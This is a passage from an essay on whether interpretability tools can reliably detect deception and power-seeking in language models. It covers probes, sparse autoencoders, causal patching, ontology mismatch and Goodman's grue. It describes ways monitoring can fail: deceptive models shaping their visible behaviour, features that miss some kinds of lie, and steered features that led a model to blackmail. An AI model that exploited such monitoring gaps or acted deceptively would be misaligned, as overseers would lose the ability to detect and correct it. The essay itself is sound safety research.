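|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. In the fourth, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same circuit is an OR gate. The wiring does not make either description more correct than the other.

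Searle is right about this much, but the choice is harmless because both descriptions predict the same voltages in every case, and anyone who knows the convention can translate between them, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Similarly, if a researcher reverses the sign of every weight and of the offset, a probe for honesty becomes a probe for dishonesty, but it still separates the same replies.

Searle accepted that someone who knows the pattern in a system can predict its later stages from its earlier ones. He denied only that the program is a cause separate from the physics. An auditor can leave that question open, because warning of misaligned behaviour requires only predicting it. The auditor does have a problem when two descriptions give the same predictions for every case anyone has checked but different predictions for the rest.

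### What a feature is about

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state, such as a direction in a model's activations. The content is what that state stands for, such as deception. Researchers can specify the vehicle exactly with interpretability tools, but they have to infer the content.

Searle would deny that a network's states have any content of their own. As Preston reads him, a state's real meaning does not depend on an observer, whereas computation always does, so computation can never be enough for meaning. Many other philosophers think that a state gets its content from its role in a larger system, that is, from what causes it and what it causes. In this tradition, Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for a state to represent a property:

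- The state carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information in its task.
- The state can misrepresent the property.

The first two match the earlier distinction between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. The third is easier to overlook. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" becomes active on a story about a surprise party. This is a mistake if the feature represents malicious deceit, but correct if it represents people being kept unaware of something. A researcher could protect any label from error by widening it after each unexpected activation, to "deceit, or surprise parties, or card tricks", but the label would then not help predict whether the feature will be active on the next passage.

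To call something a mistake, an interpreter needs a standard that the system sometimes fails to meet. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that registers whether two pictures match and gets only one pair wrong. "It represents whether the pictures match" is a simple description with one exception. A more complicated description that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, so under that description the network makes no errors. They suggest two reasons to prefer the simple description. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as something to correct, and simple descriptions may predict new cases better. The interpreter does contribute something here, by counting a less accurate description as the better one.

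#### Three theories and a "deception" feature

Suppose the feature labelled "deception" is active when the model processes novels about liars or news about fraud, and also when it gives a false answer. Philosophers have several theories of how an internal state gets its meaning, and these theories imply different meanings for this feature.

On a causal theory, a state represents whatever normally causes it. Most of the text a language model processes was written by people, so text about deceit would usually cause a "deception" feature to activate, and the model's own lies would do so much less often. On this theory, the feature would therefore represent deceit as a topic.

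According to functional theories, a state's content depends on what the state does. A feature's content is closer to a plan to deceive if strengthening the feature makes the model lie, but it is just a topic if the model only writes about liars. Anthropic's researchers found both kinds among features that seemed to concern desperation, and only one of them led to blackmail when they strengthened it.

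According to teleological theories, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track. A feature that survived training because it helped the model predict what dishonest characters say would represent dishonesty in characters, even if it now also influences the model's own answers. If later training rewarded false answers and strengthened the feature for that reason, what the feature represents could change even though its direction in the activations stayed the same.

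Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a widespread view that neither causes nor uses are enough on their own to determine what an internal state represents. Causes work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while uses often leave several interpretations open. An auditor can proceed before philosophers settle this, because each theory corresponds to an experiment. Recording what activates a feature tests its causes, steering tests its effects, and tracking it through training tests its history. If an auditor reports "deception" after running only the first experiment, readers should take it as a claim about what activates the feature.

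### Reading beliefs and goals

Even a correct list of a model's active concepts may not show what the model believes or wants. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". A model might also take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing that a war has started, wanting one to start, or merely supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls interpreting these attitudes propositional interpretability. His proposed long-term goal is thought logging, a system that would record a model's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a new goal of making the move, and then the move itself.

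Chalmers bases the idea on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants from those facts alone. Researchers have nearly all of this knowledge for a neural network, though nobody has it for a person. Chalmers also tries to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70 without having beliefs or desires in the full sense, and a log could record states of this kind.

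One of the better examples in Chalmers's survey of methods comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on the game and built probes that read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations representing a black piece on one square to those representing a white piece, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece there. The activations therefore carry information about the board and affect play in the way the researchers' interpretation predicts.

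Researchers edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would give both answers. The edit changed a range of the model's answers, but "the model believes the tower is in Rome" also implies answers that the edit did not change.

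Methods like these test only propositions that a researcher chose in advance, and they mostly concern beliefs rather than goals. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of 2026 come closer to a thought log because they produce whole sentences about subjects nobody specified. Many of those sentences are false, which makes it more important to have a standard for judging whether they are true.

#### Dennett's standard

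Daniel Dennett proposed a standard between Searle's position and the idea that beliefs are objects to be discovered. He observed that people predict a chess program's moves by treating it as though it wanted to win and knew the rules, which he called the intentional stance. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description has some errors. On this view, a belief is real when attributing it yields predictions that would otherwise require far more information.

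The wall fails this test because describing it as running WordStar would require someone to specify which molecular movements count as which symbols at every instant. That would take about as long as listing the movements, and it would not help anyone predict the next movements.

Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same system, each predicting well but making different mistakes, with no further fact to show which is right. Chalmers notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from approaches that rely only on behaviour. Safety researchers have a particular reason to do the same, because a deceptive model controls the behaviour that others see. But researchers can also apply Dennett's standard to a model's activations, by asking whether a description of them is shorter than the activations themselves and predicts how they will change next.

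### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network can meet the field's own standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could, for example, check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. These methods have different intermediate steps, so a network that uses one isn't necessarily using the other.

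The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possibility. They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and then for ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They had already excluded readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR does not explain the total.

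This first standard is weak, because a part that can compute XOR on its own may not be the part that the whole network relies on. The usual remedy is causal intervention. In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that match its intermediate steps even when researchers alter their activations. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Intervention therefore did not identify a single algorithm, or a single place in the network where it ran.

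The median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four functions. Language models use the same neurons for a vast number of tasks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations than a network with neurons to spare. Nobody can check this with the exhaustive search that Méloux and colleagues used, because language models are too large.

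They also discuss the practical reply that several explanations do no harm if they all predict the system and help people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds for a small network that computes XOR, because all four possible inputs were tested, but not for a language model, where almost every possible input is untested. Even for the small network, two explanations could lead to different predictions about the effect of damaging a neuron or training the network further.

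### Interventions that create their own effect

Interventions can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute that began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues warned that patching could activate dormant pathways, which are routes through the network that play no part in its normal operation.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is lying and −1 when it is honest, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher patches along the direction that gives both numbers equal weight, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, copying the value from a lie into an honest run:

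$$h' = (-1, 0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot v - (-1,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The first number differs between lies and honest answers, but the model doesn't use it. The second affects the output but carries no information about lying. Because the direction distinguishes lies from honest answers and patching along it changes what the model does, the researcher would naturally conclude that it represents lying and that the model uses it to lie. Patching each number separately would have revealed the mistake, since neither change alters the output.

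Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that explanations found in this way can still predict and control the network. That is a good reply if the purpose is control, but it is not enough for an auditor. Showing that a researcher can make a model lie by manipulating an internal pathway does not show that the model uses that pathway when it lies without intervention.

### Translations that do the work themselves

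A network may spread one step of an algorithm over many neurons instead of giving each step its own, so researchers first translate the activations into another set of numbers and look for the steps there. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example that both pairs match. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Sets of individual neurons did not line up with this algorithm, but the rotated activations of one layer did.

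A rotation is a simple translation, but the definition of a match does not require simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, under conditions that they consider mild:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as texts do.
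- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer can in principle lead to any output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

This resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, but it is stronger, because the match survives the interventions that were supposed to exclude such cases. The test works as follows. Let $\phi$ be the translation, which has to be reversible, and suppose that one part of the translated numbers is meant to hold an intermediate step. The researcher translates the activations from two inputs, moves that part from the second into the first, and translates back:

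$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_1)\ \text{with the chosen part taken from}\ \phi(h_2)\big)$$

The network then continues from $h'$. The test succeeds if its output is what the algorithm would give after the same exchange.

One experiment used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, in that order, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. If the network follows this algorithm, and researchers replace its result for the first step with the result from a sentence in which the first person gives, its answer should change to "Kristi".

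Sutter and colleagues trained complex translations to pass this test on Pythia, a family of open language models. The translations reached 100% accuracy on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the accuracy cannot reflect an algorithm inside them. A random network's activations still carry enough information to distinguish one input sentence from another. A sufficiently powerful translation can compute the answer from this information and then alter the activations so that the model outputs the right name.

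#### Limiting the translation

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, and the results partly support it. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A complex translation scored almost perfectly before training began and throughout it. A linear translation, which is essentially a rotation, scored higher as the model's performance improved.

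Researchers have no agreed reason for allowing only linear translations, however. Some small networks store information in ways that no linear translation can recover. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores this way, but researchers who look mainly for linear representations would tend to miss one. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, which suggests that these translations too had learned part of the answer. Researchers never resolved the same argument about powerful probes. The interpreter's choice of which translations to allow is an assumption about how networks store information.

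#### Trying fresh cases

An interpretation can also be tested on new cases, which doesn't require deciding in advance what counts as simple. Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on entirely different ones. It failed because it depended on the particular names. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so new cases help only if they differ from the training cases in whatever the translation might depend on.

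Geiger and colleagues answer the triviality arguments by appealing to this kind of prediction. They accept that every network implements every algorithm if any translation is allowed, because the translation gives a researcher real control over the network. But they deny that every such fact explains something. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation when the pictures are shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also manage with arrows pointing up or down. An explanation that covers only the shapes and faces already seen gives no reason to expect this.

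They cite evidence that the same approach works for language models. Huang and colleagues used linear translations to locate the steps of an algorithm. They found that this helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, where other prediction methods could fail. The task was to judge whether a price fell between two numbers, and one alteration was to give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

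### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers can also use untrained networks to test how much of a readable result comes from the tools. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Another language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it helped that model pick out the words that activate the feature.

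In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so that nothing in the input stayed constant. Words recur in ordinary text, and a random network still gives a word similar activations each time it appears. An SAE can therefore produce a feature for the word "Tuesday" from a network that has learned nothing. The label correctly describes when the feature is active, but the pattern was already in the text.

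Comparison with random networks can also show what training adds. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word or word fragment $i$. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In random networks the features stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer. In trained networks they became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if the network had formed more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. Their point is that a high average score for readability does not show that they have.

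In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. One version fixed the direction of every feature at random, and another fixed what each feature responds to. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to make precise changes to the model's knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

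The features could still have been meaningful, because an SAE with fixed directions can learn when each feature should be active. In the third version, a direction could keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a learned component three-quarters as large as the random one. The experiment shows that the standard scores barely depend on whether an SAE has found the right directions, so a good score does not show that it has.

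Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many the SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of all the features, even though these SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The best kind recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Such SAEs could therefore miss a rarely active goal and still score well on explained variance.

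### How much depends on the interpreter

Some of this dependence on the interpreter is permanent. A circuit doesn't determine that high voltage means 1, just as an activation doesn't determine which English word is its correct label. These choices don't matter to an auditor, because descriptions that differ only in them lead to the same predictions. Searle's deepest argument therefore has the least bearing on whether interpretability can anticipate misbehaviour.

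The larger danger is underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. Suppose two auditors examine the same feature, and one labels it "is deceiving the user" and the other "text about deception". If every transcript they have contains both the model deceiving the user and text about deception, the labels fit equally well. If the first label is right, the feature should also be active when the model lies without any mention of deceit, whereas if the second is right, it should not. The choice between the labels is therefore not a matter of taste, because whether the feature is active in such a transcript does not depend on the auditor.

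Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared lies with identically worded honest answers. Anyone who had labelled the direction behind their character-based detector "deception" would have wrongly expected it to pick out the false denials.

An interpretation is a claim about the model only to the extent that it rules out some possible results. An auditor can make it rule out more by writing down what a label implies before looking at new cases, checking that the same procedure does not produce equally good labels for an untrained network, and choosing cases where the most plausible rival label implies a different result. Few labels in published audits have been tested in all three ways, and the rest are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

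Forecasting is the hardest use of a label because it applies the label to cases nobody has tested. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke argued that no finite number of tests can exclude every rival interpretation. Tests can exclude the rivals that someone has thought of, so it is important to know whether the model's own categories are ones that people would think of.

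## Whether models sort the world into human categories

A label can mislead even after passing every test an auditor thinks of, because the model may divide the world into different categories than the auditor does. For example, a model might have one category for lies, bluffs at cards and tactful silences, and none for lies alone. An auditor looking for "deception" would find something close to it and misjudge borderline cases. Alignment researchers call this problem ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of categories used to describe the world. *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment* describes it as the problem of translating human concepts and values into a network's ontology, though the post also questions whether networks have an ontology at all.

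Three hypotheses suggest that the mismatch should be small. They concern the features inside networks, the structure of the physical world, and the way networks represent similarity.

### The same features in different networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed universality, the idea that similar features, with similar connections between them, form in different networks and for different tasks. They called the claim speculative. One of their main examples was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, which they found in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They also found unexpected neurons that respond when one side of a small patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth. These seem to help a network find the edges of objects in front of blurred backgrounds. A network can therefore use a category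 that is unfamiliar to people but easy to understand once someone has worked it out.

Curves are a favourable case, because almost any efficient way of describing images would include them. Researchers have since looked for shared features in language models, where the concepts are more abstract. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary for four small language models from different families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four had to use the same list of features. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on one model each. All four models used most of the features about equally, and descriptions of the features carried over from model to model.

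*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result. When two models read the same text, about 24 of the 32 features active in one were also active in the other. This held even for a model that was not used to train the dictionary.

However, Ognev and colleagues trained their SAE to produce shared features by requiring each model's features to help reconstruct the other models' activations. The experiment shows that a common set of categories can describe all four models well, but it doesn't rule out other sets. Separately trained SAEs learn mostly different features, even when only the random seed differs. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tried.

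### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that a wide range of capable learners, including people, will arrive at the same categories. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, this happens because the structure of the physical world makes some summaries more useful than others. His standard example is a gas in a closed box. The molecules collide so chaotically that detailed knowledge of their positions soon becomes useless for prediction. The gas's energy, volume and number of molecules contain nearly all the information that is still useful.

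Wentworth calls such a summary a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Suppose the gas has settled, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the molecules in the left and right halves of the box, and $\Lambda$ is the temperature:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) \approx P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0$$

The left-hand formula expresses mediation, which means that someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the right half by measuring the left. The right-hand formula expresses redundancy. $H$ is the uncertainty about the temperature that remains after examining one half, and it is close to zero because either half is enough to work out the temperature. A list of every molecule's position would satisfy mediation but fail redundancy, since nobody could recover the whole list from one half of the box.

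Different observers' summaries can be translated into each other if they meet both conditions. Suppose a person's summary satisfies mediation and a model's satisfies redundancy. Once the person's summary is known, the two halves vary independently. But the model's summary can be worked out from either half, with the same result. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so the person's summary determines the model's. If both summaries meet both conditions, the same argument applies in the other direction, and the model's summary also determines the person's.

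The result applies only to natural latents, and nobody has shown that deception is one. If the "parts" are different kinds of lie, redundancy requires that what they all have in common can be identified from any one kind. Probes trained on one kind of lie have often failed on others, which suggests that a simple probe, at least, cannot identify it this way. The mathematics of natural abstractions is much more developed than the experiments, and the closest large-scale tests come from work on a related hypothesis.

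### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and a good enough learner would recover the same world from either. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for all of a network's tasks as the number of tasks grows, because larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and because networks tend towards simple solutions.

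They prove a version of this for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity between such a network's representations of observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, these frequencies would be the same for pictures and captions, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

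To test the hypothesis on real models, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the $k$ others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted the matches:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures and each $N_k(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of item $i$. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

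#### What the models agree about

Some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated. On many measures, chance similarity rises with the number of dimensions in the activations. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for it, the convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall layout, which depend on how far apart items are, but remained on measures of which items are closest together.

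*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours to the shortest set of links joining all the items. The agreement weakened when the distances also had to match.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still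 had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and text models share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently.

They also found that, among the newest language models, more capable ones no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this partly to poor captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed ones. Better captions also raised the overlap above 0.3, though it stayed well below the roughly 0.5 they found between models of the same type. The experiment used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so it supports convergence on coarse categories but doesn't overturn Koepke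 and colleagues' finding about fine ones. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the hypothesis is that models agree completely, but the evidence for it relies on one of the weaker criteria for agreement.

An auditor often needs fine distinctions. Every model may share the broad category "dishonest", but that category includes both lying to spare someone's feelings and lying to avoid being shut down. In Koepke and colleagues' tests on image captions, language models agreed closely with one another on fine distinctions. But models could all share a category that no person has, so their agreement doesn't show that they use human categories.

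### Stakenborg's objection

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Stakenborg (2026) accepts that models are converging but denies that this shows they are learning the world's own categories. The argument begins with the example of a gas, which should be the best case for natural abstractions.

**Summaries involve choices.** To describe a gas by a few numbers, physicists have to treat many different arrangements of molecules as the same, a step called coarse-graining. They define its entropy, for instance, by dividing the possible arrangements into cells and counting, and the laws governing the molecules do not determine how large the cells should be. Stakenborg concludes that the "natural" description already depends on the observer.

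The size of the cells is a weak example, because changing it adds a constant to the entropy and does not change predictions about the gas. It is as harmless as choosing whether high voltage means 0 or 1. The choice of which quantities to keep matters more, because observers with other instruments or purposes might keep different ones, and an AI system could be such an observer.

**Physical theories do not merge smoothly.** Ray optics treats light as straight lines and predicts infinite brightness where the rays focus. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes, but physicists still need the rays to explain how the fringes are arranged. Stakenborg argues that physics is a patchwork of such theories, each suited to its own scale, so there may be no single description of reality for all learners to reach. This is a good objection to the Platonic hypothesis, but it is less of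 a problem for auditors because learners could agree about the scale of human affairs, where deception and power-seeking belong, even if nobody unifies physics.

People select the data that models are trained on. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, people photograph what interests them, and writers use human categories. Satellite images and medical scans broaden the selection, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided what to record.

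Stakenborg therefore thinks models may be converging only because developers train similar networks on similar human data. A model trained only on cosmology or protein folding might develop categories with no human counterpart. The tests of convergence described above cannot rule this out, because they used models trained on pictures and text that people had made or chosen.

Chess offers some evidence on the other side. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2022 that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Learning to play well seems to have been enough to produce these concepts. A model that deals with people might likewise need to keep track of what they believe, whatever data it learned from. However, chess has the same fixed rules for every player,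 and a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations.

### When shared data would be enough

Auditors can accept Stakenborg's conclusion and continue their work. They need a model's categories to match people's, regardless of whether the match comes from the structure of the world or from training on human writing. Language models learn to predict people who lie, suspect each other and confess, which would be hard to do well without something close to the concept of a lie. Stakenborg agrees that such convergence may be useful in practice, but points out that it depends on how developers happen to train their models.

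Models' categories could drift from human ones once human data stop shaping what models learn. Rewarding a model for results encourages it to learn any distinction that improves them, including ones no person has drawn. Training on text written by other models could pass on distinctions that nobody has checked. Scientific measurements may require categories that ordinary language lacks. Such training would not erase what a model had already learned from people, so the mismatch might appear first in its newest skills, where people are also least able to judge its work. Auditors can look for this mismatch by retesting their labels after each stage of training, as researchers did when they found that chat training had made some lies harder to detect.

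### Categories people do not have

Training a model on human data does not guarantee that it learns human categories. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs in ways that people could not see but that made a classifier mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They then labelled each altered picture with the classifier's mistaken answer and trained a new classifier on the results. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new classifier recognised animals in unaltered photographs far more often than chance would allow. It had learned from patterns that people cannot see but that do help to tell cats from dogs in photographs. An auditor who had labelled one of those patterns "cat" would have found the label accurate on ordinary pictures.

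Sharkey and colleagues collect other examples from the same period. Image models recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. People would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards. These examples show that a model can give the answers people expect while using categories people would not, but the models were much weaker than today's, so the examples do not show how common such mismatches are now.

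### Dictionaries that redraw a concept

Researchers' tools can also add to the mismatch with human categories. When Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained larger SAEs on the same small model in 2023, some features split into several. For example, a single feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, became separate features for different kinds of base64 text. No SAE size is the correct one, and "deception" might be one feature in a small SAE and a dozen in a large one, with separate features for fraud, lies in fiction and lies to the user.

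Chanin and colleagues described a less obvious problem in 2024, which they called feature absorption. One SAE feature appeared to mean "starts with S", but it was silent on the word "short", which had a feature of its own. The penalty on the strength of features explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as $a + b$, where $a$ stands for "starts with S", $b$ stands for the rest of the word's meaning, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Two dictionaries can rebuild this activation perfectly:

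| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths used for "short" | Loss if $\lambda$ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 and 1 | 0.2 |
| $a$ and $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 and 1.41 | 0.141 |

The dictionary with the combined direction has the lower loss, so training favours it. The feature for "short" absorbs the information about the first letter, and the general feature stays off.

The label "starts with S" would be correct for most words, but examining the feature itself would not reveal the exceptions. The same could happen with a feature for deception. If one kind of deceit, such as lying about test results, appeared often enough in the SAE's training data to get its own feature, the general "deception" feature might not activate when the model lied in that way. Monitoring the general feature would then miss a common form of deception.

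### Teaching people a model's categories

If a model has categories that people lack, people can sometimes learn them. In 2023, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They discarded concepts that another network could not learn from examples, and those that already seemed to be present in human games. Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles of the same kinds.

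Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The study also does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so its moves could serve as the right answers for the grandmasters, but an auditor trying to learn a model's own version of "deception" would have no such answers.

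### Searching for "deception" and "power-seeking"

An auditor who looks for a human concept in a model may find only part of it. *The Story So Far*, a post about interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a model might represent cats as animals, as pets and as metaphors in different directions, and that ethical ideas are more likely to be split in this way. If deception is split, a probe for one kind would miss the others. If the model's category is instead wider than the human one, the auditor gets false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct detections when serious deception is rare.

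Deception is probably easier to look for than power-seeking. People often write about lying, and a lie can be defined as a mismatch between what a speaker believes and says, both of which are useful for a language model to track. Power-seeking is a more theoretical idea. Safety researchers use the term for an agent that gathers more influence or resources than its task requires, but a model may have no category that matches this definition. It might instead have one for steps that make later steps easier, which would cover saving a backup, requesting a password and disabling a monitor. An auditor who labelled the corresponding feature "power-seeking" would find it active in almost every long task, and might then dismiss it when the model really was seeking power.

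Auditors can rely less on human words by starting from behaviour. For instance, they can record which internal states accompany acts of sabotage and treat those states as a warning, even if nobody can name them. This is often good enough for detection, but developers cannot tell from a state they can't name what the model is inclined to do.

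## Whether evidence about a model now can settle what it will do later

Even if an auditor has found the right internal states, labelled them correctly and checked that the model's categories match human ones, all the evidence comes from inputs the model has already processed. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *AI & Society* that no amount of such evidence can show how a model will behave later, and he calls both interpretability and alignment "fool's errands". His argument builds on two older puzzles, one about the colour of emeralds and one about addition.

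### Green and grue

Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, so people expect the next one to be green too. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to justify that expectation. The definition depends on a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If those emeralds support "all emeralds are green", they seem to give equal support to "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Neither hypothesis requires any emerald to change colour, and they differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

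Goodman's riddle is why people are right to ignore grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that we need to separate predicates that can support predictions, which Goodman called projectible, from those that can't.

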